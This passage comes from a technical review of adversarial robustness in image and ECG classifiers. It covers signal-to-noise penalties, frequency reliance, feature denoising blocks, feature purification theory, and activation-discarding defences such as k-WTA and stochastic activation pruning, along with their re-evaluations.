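where the sums run over the wrong classes. The first two terms push the correct score towards 1 and the others towards 0. The third penalises any rival that comes within 1 of the correct score, and the last penalises the noise-to-signal ratio. Misclassified examples get only the first two terms. Ma and Liang set ε to 1, the full amplitude of the signal, and chose β = 0.5 on validation data. Because other terms already hold the correct score near 1, the penalty must work mainly by shrinking ‖w‖₁. It reduces the noise more than it strengthens the signal.

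The experiments tested the method on the MIT-BIH collection of 109,446 heartbeats in five classes, using a fully connected network and a 30-layer convolutional one. At a noise level of 0.1, a tenth of the full amplitude, the penalised convolutional network was 75% accurate against 20 steps of PGD and just over 71% accurate against 100 steps. The fully connected network was 69% and 61% accurate, respectively. Its accuracy on clean data was 90%, compared with 92% after ordinary training.

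Under the 100-step attack, the penalised fully connected network was more accurate than all eight other versions at every noise level except 0.01. Those eight included three adversarially trained networks and one trained with the same loss minus the penalty. The experiment therefore intervened on the ratio, and this raised robustness to PGD.

The results are less favourable under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the scores at thousands of random points near the input. SPSA has less information than PGD and would normally be weaker, yet it cut the fully connected network's accuracy at noise level 0.1 to about 51%. When a gradient-free attack does better than PGD, it is a common symptom of gradient masking. Ma and Liang ran SPSA on only the first 162 recordings in each class, so the choice of recordings may explain part of the gap. But the ranking also changed, with the network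 adversarially trained at 0.1 doing better against SPSA than the penalised one between noise levels of 0.05 and 0.1. The penalty probably helps, but less than it appeared to against PGD.

Later work on the penalty also used heart recordings. *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (2020) applied it to recordings from the standard twelve-lead examination. It added the penalty and the margin term to the loss only from the eleventh pass through the training data, to help training converge. *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) evaluated networks by their average accuracy over a range of noise levels.

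Neither study shows whether the penalty would work on photographs. Each MIT-BIH heartbeat consists of 187 numbers, while a standard ImageNet input has 150,528. An attacker can therefore combine small effects across about 800 times as many values in an image, and an image network usually has far more units that might switch.

### How far an attack moves the features

A ratio can also come from an actual attack, which avoids the linear approximation. Let φ(x) be the features that a classifier computes from an image and x′ the attacked image. The relative feature deviation is

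ρ(x) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖φ(x)‖₂

A value of 0.1 means that the attack moved the features by a tenth of their own length. Liao and colleagues measured the same quantity, but with a different norm, at each layer to show that perturbations grow inside a network.

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) used the signal-to-noise ratio to explain why a kind of classifier that detects images made by diffusion models is hard to defend. Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. One detector, DIRE, runs an image backwards into noise, regenerates the image from that noise and records how much each pixel differs from the original. A diffusion model reproduces generated images more accurately than real photographs, so a small difference suggests a fake. Another, LaRE², adds noise once to a compressed version of the image and measures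 how badly the diffusion model predicts that noise.

Jiang and colleagues trained each detector separately on images from four generators, then tested it on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. A 100-step version of PGD with a budget of 8/255 cut accuracy to nearly zero in every case. The attack computed gradients through the whole reconstruction process, so it took full account of how each detector works. They then tried adversarial training, with these results:

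| Source of generated images | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

For DIRE, the average ρ was close to 0.9 with all four generators. The attack changed the features almost as much as possible, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that too little signal remained intact for training to use. ρ was lower for LaRE², and its robust accuracy was highest on FLUX, where the attack changed its features comparatively little. Adversarial training also reduced ρ.

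These results fit the signal-to-noise account but don't establish it. A detector that called every image real would score 50% under any attack, because half the test images are real. Seven of the eight robust accuracies in the table are below 50%. The apparent link between a low ρ and a usable defence therefore rests on a single success, LaRE² on FLUX.

The two detectors also had different adversarial training. To save computation, Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE's classifier by perturbing the reconstruction differences directly, by at most 0.0089 per value for the largest budget. The test attack changed the pixels instead, and the reconstruction could turn those changes into larger or differently shaped ones that the training never covered. LaRE² was trained on perturbed pixels, although its training attack ignored the gradient through the reconstruction error. Its classifier also receives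 the image along with the error, so some of its robustness may come from ordinary image features. Either difference could explain DIRE's failure without appealing to ρ.

The measure also shares the weakness of Liao and colleagues' denominator, which counts the whole feature. If a feature is about 100 for every image and the classes differ by only 1, a deviation of 1% can reverse the decision. Another problem appears with a third detector, AEROBLADE, which uses a single distance that is already small for most images. An attack on a real photograph can at most reduce that distance to zero, which gives ρ = 1. An attack on a generated image can increase it without limit, which makes ρ very large. Values of ρ may therefore not be comparable between detectors, or even between the two classes of one detector.

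Within one detector, ρ distinguishes adversarial perturbations from random ones. In most of the settings Jiang and colleagues compared, attacks on the detector itself moved its features most, attacks made for a detector trained on another generator moved them less, and random noise moved them least. With random noise limited to 8/255, DIRE still had about 85% accuracy on the FLUX images and LaRE² about 75%.

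The detectors are also an extreme case in which the useful signal resembles noise. When Jiang and colleagues used a diffusion model to clean images before detection, accuracy on unattacked images fell to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because the cleaning erased the faint reconstruction errors that the detectors depend on.

### The ratio at each spatial frequency

An image can also be written as a sum of wave patterns of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies vary slowly across the picture and carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. A Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, define the signal-to-noise ratio at frequency r as

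SNR(r) = E_r(x) / E_r(δ)

where E_r is the average squared strength of all the waves with frequency r, x is the image and δ the perturbation. In natural images this energy falls steeply as the frequency rises. White noise has the same energy at every frequency, so the ratio must fall too. Luo and colleagues measured the ratio for four ordinary corruptions and four attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and found a similar decline. At high frequencies, the perturbations had more energy than the image.

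They scaled each perturbation to 10% of the image's energy, much more than the usual limit. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 adds a perturbation with only about 0.4% of the image's energy. A weaker perturbation of the same shape would still give a declining signal-to-noise ratio, but it would exceed the image's energy only at higher frequencies, if at all.

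From the decline, Luo and colleagues infer that low-frequency features are robust and high-frequency features are not. Their method, I-ASIDE, measures how much a given classifier relies on each:

1. Divide the frequencies into eight bands, from lowest to highest.
2. Filter each test image in all 256 possible ways, keeping some bands and setting the others to zero.
3. Run the filtered images through the classifier and record the average logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. Subtract the value for images with every band removed. The result, v, is the worth of that combination of bands.
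4. Credit each band with the average increase in v when it joins the others, taken over every order in which the bands could be added. This average is the band's Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.
5. Rescale the eight credits to add up to 1, after subtracting the smallest.
6. Combine them into a single score, using weights that shrink by a factor of 0.75 from each band to the next. The score is the distance from the result for a classifier that uses all bands equally.

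Averaging over orders matters because the amount a band adds depends on which bands come before it. With two bands, for example, v might be 2 for the low band alone, 0.5 for the high band alone and 3 for both. The low band adds 2 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its credit is 2.25. The high band adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.75. The two credits sum to 3, the value for both bands.

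Luo and colleagues applied the method to a range of standard ImageNet classifiers, using 200 images. Classifiers with higher scores made fewer errors on corrupted images, and FGSM and PGD attacks lowered the probability they gave to the correct class by less. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches that exchange information, relied more on low frequencies than most convolutional networks did. A network's score did not correlate with its number of parameters.

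This is a correlation between networks, and it is partly fitted, since Luo and colleagues chose the factor of 0.75 to get the best correlation with robustness. They measured the average change in the correct class's probability instead of robust accuracy. One network can show a smaller change than another even if the attack fools both on every image. Their attack budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.2, which is three to six times the usual 8/255 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

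The score also ignores direction, because its formula takes an absolute difference. A classifier that used only the highest band would score 0.30, which is within the range of roughly 0.26 to 0.36 for the networks on Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan's conference poster, *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness*. The eight separate credits are therefore more informative than the single number.

In one experiment, they deliberately changed the frequencies in the images, training the same network on three versions of STL-10, a small photo collection. One version was complete, one kept only the class information below a cut-off frequency, and one kept only the information above it. They filled the missing frequencies with those of other randomly chosen images. The network trained on low-frequency information generalised better to new images than the one trained on high-frequency information,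 and noise disturbed it less.

But the noise in that test was random, so a network that ignores most frequencies avoids most of it. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into the frequencies that the network uses. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite low-frequency attacks that people cannot see.

Even with random noise, a higher signal-to-noise ratio does not always go with better classification. *Signal to noise dynamics and feature robustness in convolutional neural networks*, a Rhodes University thesis, tracks the ratio through the layers of several networks that process brain scans with marked tumours. The marks are used to separate the tumour signal from the background. At each layer, a linear classifier tests how well the activations predict the class. The noise is either the natural background of the scans or added Gaussian noise.

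In VGG16 and VGG19, which are plain chains of layers, accuracy rose and fell with the signal-to-noise ratio. ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which have connections that skip layers, stayed accurate while the ratio declined or fluctuated. The thesis concludes that the ratio alone does not reliably predict classification performance. It also lists EfficientNet-B0 among the networks most sensitive to corruption, whereas Luo and colleagues found a later EfficientNet about as robust as the vision transformers. The two studies used different versions, images and tests, but their results are a reason not to infer a network's robustness from its family.

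### Brain-guided networks

Some of the strongest evidence that robust networks rely on low frequencies came from attempts to make networks more like brains. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, studied a network rewarded during training for grouping images as neurons in the mouse visual cortex do. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, this training raised the average smallest perturbation that fooled the network from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255.

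They then mixed the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another from a different class, and checked which class the network predicted. The mouse-guided network favoured the low-frequency image at cut-offs where an ordinary network still favoured the high-frequency one. A network guided by monkey neurons showed the same tendency, but less strongly.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with no connection to brains. CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks or corruptions were fooled by perturbations with more low-frequency energy than those that fooled ordinary networks. Across all the classifiers, those fooled by lower-frequency perturbations also needed larger perturbations to fool them. On ImageNet, frequency explained less of the variation between networks, and Li and colleagues suggested that some robust features of larger images may not be low-frequency.

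Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether reliance on spatial frequency causes the robustness of brain-guided networks. They started with seven networks, each trained to match human brain scans from a different region of the visual system. Networks guided by regions later in visual processing were more robust. Networks guided by random signals, or by scans matched to the wrong images, showed no such gain.

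Shao and colleagues attacked each network with PGD at 4/255 and measured how the energy of the successful perturbations was distributed across frequencies, to find out which frequencies the network relied on. A perturbation of limited size should concentrate on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. They then correlated the share of energy in each frequency band with the gain in robustness across the seven guided networks and three of the controls.

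The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, as the low-frequency hypothesis predicts. It was 0.98 for the band from 28 to 56 cycles. Earlier research had found that people depend on this middle band to recognise objects, and Shao and colleagues call it the "human channel". The correlation was −0.81 for the highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles, but it was also −0.67 between 7 and 14 cycles, so robustness did not simply fall as frequency rose.

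Shao and colleagues next trained new networks to rely on chosen frequency bands. A Fourier transform gives each wave in an image a strength and a phase, and the phase sets the position of the wave's peaks. In either 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside the chosen band, so that only that band still showed recognisable structure. They trained five networks for each condition and tested them with PGD on unaltered images, at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

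| Band left intact in the altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Low frequencies, in three versions | About the same or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |

The training shifted the networks' reliance to the intended bands. Relying more on the human channel made networks less robust, even though reliance on that channel correlated almost perfectly with robustness among the brain-guided networks. The low-frequency networks became more robust, as predicted, but only slightly, despite a much larger shift in reliance than in the brain-guided networks. When Shao and colleagues filtered the images instead of scrambling the phases, the low-frequency networks became no more robust.

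They also ran the experiment in reverse, scrambling one band and leaving the rest intact. Scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced robustness more than scrambling the human channel did. Low-frequency information therefore contributes to robustness but doesn't account for most of the gain from brain guidance. Shao and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from tighter, more separable classes in the network's representation, and that the shift in frequencies is a by-product. They did not test that explanation directly in these experiments.

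Phase scrambling also shows that the spectral ratio measures how much energy an image has at a frequency, but not whether that energy helps to identify the class. Scrambling all the phases can make the object unrecognisable, but it leaves the strength of every wave unchanged, so for a given perturbation, SNR(r) is essentially the same before and after scrambling.

The experiment changed the networks' training data but not their architecture. Li and colleagues had instead placed a fixed blurring layer in front of a network and reported that it protected against both attacks and corruptions. Shao and colleagues caution that such a layer also changes the gradients used in training and in attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether low frequencies improve robustness or the layer only weakens the attack.

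## Denoising features in an ImageNet classifier

Xie and colleagues put filters inside the network instead of in front of it, and trained them together with the other layers. Their study, posted in 2018 and published in 2019, was an early large-scale test of whether removing noise from a network's features makes the network more robust.

### Noisy feature maps

Xie and colleagues got the idea by comparing pictures of the same channel's activations on clean and perturbed versions of several photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. As with the digital clock, the perturbed versions activated the channel in irrelevant areas. They assumed that strong activations normally mark meaningful content, so they treated these extra activations as noise.

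Xie and colleagues could see this noise but found it hard to measure. Adding a filter to a network and retraining it changes the size and spread of all its activations, so a smaller disturbance may only mean that everything in the layer is smaller. A signal-to-noise ratio would correct for a uniform change in size, but they did not report one. Their experiments show how the filters affect accuracy but not whether the ratio rose.

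### The denoising block

At each position in a feature map, a layer holds a list of activations, one per channel. A denoising block processes these lists in three steps:

1. Replace the list at each position with a weighted average of the lists at all positions.
2. Mix the channels of the averaged list using learned weights, separately at each position. This is a 1×1 convolution.
3. Add the result to the block's original input. This is a residual connection.

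In symbols, with x_i as the list at position i and W as the learned mixing weights:

y_i = (1/C) Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) x_j

output_i = x_i + W y_i

The first line is called non-local means. The function f gives more weight to positions whose features resemble those at position i, wherever they are in the picture, and C sets the scale. In the "Gaussian" version, f is the exponential of a learned similarity score and C is the sum of the weights, which makes the calculation equivalent to self-attention, the averaging step in transformer networks. In the "dot product" version, f is the dot product of the features at the two positions, C is the number of positions, and nothing is learned.

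Suppose an activation has a signal of 2 and noise of 0.5, and averaging over similar positions gives a signal of 2 with no noise. If the block adds this average to the input, the signal becomes 4 and the noise stays at 0.5. The block thus raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 4 to 8 without deleting anything.

Averaging removes the errors only if they cancel across positions. Errors of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, but an error of +0.5 at all four positions remains in the average. An attacker who knows the filter can look for errors that don't cancel. Xie and colleagues therefore used adversarial training, in which the attack computes its gradients through the blocks, so that the network could learn to remove the noise an attacker would produce.

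They also tried three simpler filters that use only a 3×3 neighbourhood. A bilateral filter weights the neighbours by similarity, a mean filter weights them equally, and a median filter takes the middle value in each channel, which removes isolated outliers.

### What the blocks add to adversarial training

Xie and colleagues added four blocks to ResNet-152, one at the end of each main stage. They trained the network only on perturbed images, made with 30 steps of PGD at 16/255. Even without the blocks, training took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

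The tests used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the same budget. The targeted attack pushed the network towards a randomly chosen class for each image. An image counted as correct if the network still gave the right class.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean images | 10 PGD steps | 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four Gaussian blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

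The best earlier result under the 10-step attack was 27.9%, from a variant of adversarial training called adversarial logit pairing. The new network beat it by 27.8 percentage points, and the version without blocks beat it by 24.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from better adversarial training and a different underlying network, and the blocks added 3.2 points.

The blocks also raised accuracy on clean images by 3 points. The 2,000-step attack lowered accuracy by 23.1 points in the plain network and by 22.7 points in the network with blocks. If the blocks worked mainly by removing the attacker's noise, they should have reduced this drop more. They may instead help an adversarially trained network classify images in general.

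The filtering itself helped, and extra capacity does not explain the gain. Xie and colleagues tested a "null" block that kept the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but had no filter. It had as many adjustable weights as the mean, median and dot-product denoising blocks. They also tried adding four ordinary ResNet blocks. Every kind of denoising block did better than both alternatives in attacks of up to 100 steps.

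But Xie and colleagues concluded that denoising alone is not enough. Filtering helped only when combined with the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection. Under a 100-step attack, removing the convolution cut accuracy from 45.5% to 36.8%. That is worse than having no denoising blocks at all, since the plain network had 39.2% accuracy even after 2,000 steps. Without the residual connection, the network failed to train.

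The choice of filter mattered more against attacks made without access to the network. The test used the five best attack programs from a 2017 competition, with a budget of 32/255, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. The plain network scored 43.1%, the null block 44.1% and the non-local Gaussian block 46.4%. The three local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, no clear improvement on the null block. Placing a non-local block after every residual block raised the score to 49.5%.

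Liao and colleagues' pixel denoiser, which had won the defence track of that competition, scored 0.04% on the same test. A network with denoising blocks won the 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attack programs, about ten points ahead of the runner-up. These attackers could not tailor their perturbations to the blocks, so the white-box tests in the table are better evidence of how the network performs against an informed attacker.

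Xie and colleagues also trained networks with denoising blocks on clean images only. Their accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.2 points of the plain network's 78.9%, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated training runs. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that the blocks remove a kind of noise that appears only under attack. But they tested these networks only on clean images, so the experiment does not show whether the blocks protect a network that has had no adversarial training.

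### Later evaluations

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared eight ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images. The one with denoising blocks was the most robust against attacks with full access to the network, which the paper attributed to adversarial training. The comparison did not include the same network adversarially trained without the blocks, so it cannot isolate the blocks' effect.

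*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) did make that comparison, using an untargeted attack that raises the score of whichever wrong class scores highest. On the first 1,000 test images, at 16/255, the published network with denoising blocks kept 7.5% accuracy and the one without kept 6.3%, a difference of 12 images. The study also retrained both kinds of network for a budget of 4/255, where accuracy was 38.9% with the blocks and 39.7% without. A network without blocks reached 47.0% at that budget when trained with a different penalty, which discourages sharp bends in the network's error around each image.

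The fall from 42.6% to 7.5% comes largely from the change of attack. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a random one is usually much further from the correct class than the nearest wrong class is. It is harder to make a classifier mistake one dog breed for a wallet than for a similar breed. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, defend random targets on the grounds that confusions between similar breeds make comparisons less meaningful. But robust accuracy usually means accuracy against an attacker who can aim for any wrong class, so the 42.6% figure overstates it.

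Whether a perturbation is only noise also depends on the budget. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* describes images perturbed at 16/255 in which parts of other objects appear over the original, so some of the "noise" at this budget is visible evidence for another class. The paper questions whether a classifier should have to withstand such perturbations.

Zoran and colleagues also found a more robust design under random-target attacks at 16/255. Their network processes the features of a ResNet-152 up to 16 times. Each time, it computes an attention map, uses it to take a weighted sum of the features over all positions, and uses the result to compute the next map. Like non-local means, this combines information from the whole image, but Zoran and colleagues drew on human attention and did not set out to remove noise. The advantage of the non-local blocks may likewise come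 partly from access to the whole image. Comparing the two designs can't show whether it does, because they also differ in feature resolution and amount of computation.

### Feature purification

Adversarial training accounted for most of the robustness in these experiments. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) explain what this training changes inside a network. They prove their explanation for a small network and test it on larger ones.

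They assume that each input combines a few patterns from a large collection:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d patterns at right angles to one another. The list z gives the strength of each pattern. Only about k of its d entries are non-zero, where k is smaller than √d. The random noise ξ may be larger than the signal. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the pattern strengths, in which all the patterns have similar importance.

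The network has one layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum w·x, subtracts a threshold from its absolute value and outputs zero if the result is negative. Ideally, each neuron would respond to a single pattern, and the threshold would remove the small values that neurons produce when their patterns are absent. This is the soft-thresholding rule from the two-class model, applied to activations instead of class averages. Such a network can withstand ℓ2 perturbations of almost 1/√k, while a linear classifier, which has no threshold, already fails at about 1/√d.

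Ordinary training does not reach this ideal. Up to constant factors, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that many of the neurons end up with the weights

w ≈ M_j + (k/d) × (a weighted sum of all the other patterns)

The second part is what they call a dense mixture. Each pattern contributes very little to it, but there are a great many patterns.

An example with d = 40,000 and k = 100 shows the effect. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.0025 on each of the others, with a threshold of 0.05. In the input, 60 patterns have strength +0.1, 40 have strength −0.1 and the rest are absent, so the correct label is positive. The attacker lowers every pattern by 0.001, a hundredth of a present pattern's strength. The whole perturbation is a fifth as long as the input.

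| Network | Score on the clean input | Score after the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure neurons | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Neurons with dense mixtures | 1.5 | about −1,840 |

On the clean input, the mixture adds only 0.005 to a neuron whose own pattern is absent, and the threshold removes it. Under attack, the 39,999 tiny changes all shift the neuron in the same direction, by a total of 0.1. Nearly 40,000 neurons that should be inactive then activate and contribute to the wrong class. In the pure network, the same neurons shift by 0.001 and stay inactive.

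Mixtures form because gradient descent moves each neuron in directions that agree with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all the patterns is one such direction. Clean inputs contain too few patterns to activate the mixtures strongly, so ordinary training doesn't remove them, even with unlimited data. Perturbed inputs do activate them strongly. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training with a single-step attack removes enough of the mixtures to protect the network against every perturbation within the training budget, while changing the weights only slightly. The direction of the mixtures depends on the data, not on the network's random starting weights, which is another possible explanation for why some perturbations fool more than one network.

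Tsipras and colleagues studied a problem in which no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In the problem studied here, such a classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. The theory also treats each neuron as mostly robust with a small fragile part, instead of simply dividing features into robust and non-robust ones. A defence that discarded a whole neuron would therefore lose its robust part too.

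To test the idea in a deep network, Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, froze its lower layers and reset the rest to random values. They then trained the reset layers on clean images, followed by perturbed ones. After the clean phase, the network had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. After the adversarial phase, it had over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy. Yet the weights of most neurons in the layer they examined still pointed in nearly the same direction as before the adversarial phase.

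They stopped that phase as soon as the network matched its earlier robust accuracy, because neurons can drift or even swap roles in longer training. The experiment therefore shows that small weight changes can be enough, though adversarial training may often make larger ones.

A second test measured how many learned features it takes to reconstruct a perturbation. Perturbations that fooled ordinarily trained networks needed more features than those that fooled adversarially trained networks. The theory predicts this if the perturbations that fool ordinarily trained networks exploit dense mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li caution that real images have much more structure than their model. Their proof also covers only one hidden layer, whose thresholds follow a preset schedule instead of being learned.

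### Does adversarial training already raise the ratio?

Purification would raise the signal-to-noise ratio because it cuts a neuron's response to the attack and leaves its response to its own pattern almost intact. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) looked for related changes in three ImageNet networks by comparing each with a copy adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

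The first-layer filters of the trained copies looked smoother, with less difference between neighbouring weights. Smoothness throughout each network was measured by total variation, which adds up these differences.

| Network | Total variation, ordinary training | Total variation, adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.2 | 63.6 | 22.3% |
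| GoogLeNet | 36.5 | 22.8 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 20.0 | 36.1% |

A smooth filter averages neighbouring pixels, so fine-grained noise tends to cancel. A filter's total variation also falls if all its weights shrink by the same factor, which would not improve the signal-to-noise ratio, so Chen and colleagues' test on activations is more informative. They added random pixel noise to images and measured how much rougher the first-layer activations became. The activations became noticeably rougher in the ordinary AlexNet but hardly changed in the adversarially trained copy, where training had produced a denoising filter.

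Smoothing cannot fully explain the gain in robustness, because ResNet-50 became the most robust of the three networks without a fall in average total variation. Adversarial training also did not protect against noise and distortion in general. On images with 15 common kinds of corruption, it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 35.1% to 44.9% but lowered GoogLeNet's from 58.3% to 38.8% and ResNet-50's from 56.9% to 48.8%. It also removed useful signal, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 57.9%.

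Jiang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about an attacker's noise. In their image detectors, adversarial training reduced the relative distance that attacks moved the features. If it does the same in ImageNet classifiers, it leaves less noise for a denoising block to remove, which would help explain why the blocks added so little.

Adversarial training does not seem to remove all of the noise. Xie and colleagues also showed feature maps from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with denoising blocks, and these were still visibly noisy just before the denoising filter and cleaner just after it. But a network trained with a filter may learn to rely on it to remove noise, so these maps do not show how much noise would remain in an adversarially trained network without one.

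## Discarding activations: winner-take-all layers and channel suppression

The denoising blocks add a smoothed copy of the features and delete nothing. Other defences shrink some activations or set them to zero, on the assumption that the attacker's perturbation sits mainly in activations the network can do without. Many rules for choosing which activations to suppress introduce sudden jumps or randomness into the network, and both can cause gradient masking. Such a defence can therefore score well in robustness tests even if it doesn't raise the signal-to-noise ratio.

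### Keeping only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, changed the simple function that follows each layer's weighted sums. The usual function, called ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Theirs, k-winners-take-all or k-WTA, keeps the k largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. In their main tests, k was 10% or 20% of the layer's size. With five activations and k = 2, the rule works like this:

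before: 0.9, 2.1, 0.4, 1.52, 1.50

after: 0, 2.1, 0, 1.52, 0

Xiao and colleagues designed the rule to make the network's gradients useless to an attacker. They reasoned that if adversarial examples can't be eliminated, a network might at least make them hard to find. The rule also looks like a way to keep signal and drop noise, and Gonçalves and colleagues describe it as suppressing non-robust features.

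Suppose the next layer computes a score for the correct class by adding the second activation and twice the fourth, then subtracting twice the fifth. With k-WTA, the score is 2.1 + 3.04 = 5.14. If the fifth activation rises from 1.50 to 1.53, it displaces the fourth, and the score drops to 2.1 − 3.06 = −0.96. Just before the switch, the gradient with respect to the fifth activation is exactly zero because k-WTA has discarded it, so an attack that follows the gradient gets no signal to raise it.

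With ReLU, the same change lowers the score only from 2.14 to 2.08, and the fifth activation would have to rise by 1.07 to make the score negative, compared with just over 0.02 with k-WTA. In this example, discarding an activation that counted against the class more than doubled the score, but a change about one-fiftieth as large could then reverse the decision.

Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps are dense in a wide layer with random weights, so even a small change in the input is likely to change which activations the layer keeps. They also argued that the network can still learn because the jumps are much rarer when the weights change and the input stays fixed. To keep less than 20% of the activations, they first trained the network with a larger share and then lowered it in stages.

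Their tests on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18 networks and a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The third column below gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks, and the last gives the accuracy that remained in a later re-evaluation.

| Network | Clean | First tests | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| k-WTA (10%), ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
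| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| k-WTA (10%), adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated this defence and twelve other published ones, and circumvented them all. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The network's error swung up and down from step to step, and the attack seemed to find misclassifications by chance.

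They then moved an image slightly in a random direction and recorded the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. The margin stayed almost level, jumped, and stayed level again, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient describes only the level stretch where the image lies, so it gives no information about the next jump.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average trend over a wider neighbourhood instead of using the gradient at a single point. At each of the attack's 100 steps, they evaluated the network on 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. In the five-number example, the score does fall on average as the fifth activation rises, because that activation wins more often. The adapted attack removed almost all the claimed robustness.

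It also showed that k-WTA undermines adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU keeps about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the k-WTA version kept almost none under this attack. Adversarial training works only if the training attack finds harmful perturbations, and the jumps in k-WTA hide them from that attack too.

### Discarding activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) discards activations at random. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) treats attack and defense as a game in which the defender gains by being unpredictable. At each layer, SAP makes a fixed number of random draws from the activations, with larger activations more likely to be drawn. It sets activations that are never drawn to zero and divides each of the others by its probability of being drawn at least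 once.

With the same five activations and five draws, the activation of 2.1 survives 86% of the time and then becomes 2.44, while the activation of 0.4 survives only 28% of the time and then becomes 1.45. Dividing each surviving activation by its survival probability keeps its average value unchanged. Within that layer, pruning therefore adds random variation without changing the average signal or the average disturbance.

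SAP has the advantage of needing no retraining. Dhillon and colleagues added it to a trained CIFAR-10 network and reported higher accuracy under attack. When they added it to an adversarially trained network, it made little difference at small budgets but raised accuracy by almost 8 percentage points at 16 and 32 pixel steps. Most of these tests used FGSM, the single-step attack, with gradients averaged over several random prunings.

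Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported in 2018 that stochastic activation pruning (SAP) added no robustness, but their implementation of it was faulty. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that it left out a step in which SAP averages its output over many runs. To restore the clean accuracy, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had doubled the number of draws, which weakened the defence. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack failed for most images. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it reached its chosen wrong class less than half the time.

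Perturbations made on the same network without pruning worked better than the direct attack, succeeding against SAP 70% of the time. An attacker who knows the whole defence should do at least as well as one who ignores part of it, so the direct attack was evidently missing perturbations that existed. Dhillon and Carlini then ran the images through the defended network but took the gradients from the network without pruning, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

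### Discarding outlying predictions

A recent defence discards scores instead of activations. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, observed that an attack that changes a network's output from "dog" to "car" often leaves its intermediate layers predicting "dog". Their classifier receives noisy copies of the image at four resolutions, and several of its layers each make a prediction. A rule called CrossMax rescales these predictions so that no single layer or class dominates. In the released code, it then takes the third-highest score for each class, discarding the two highest.

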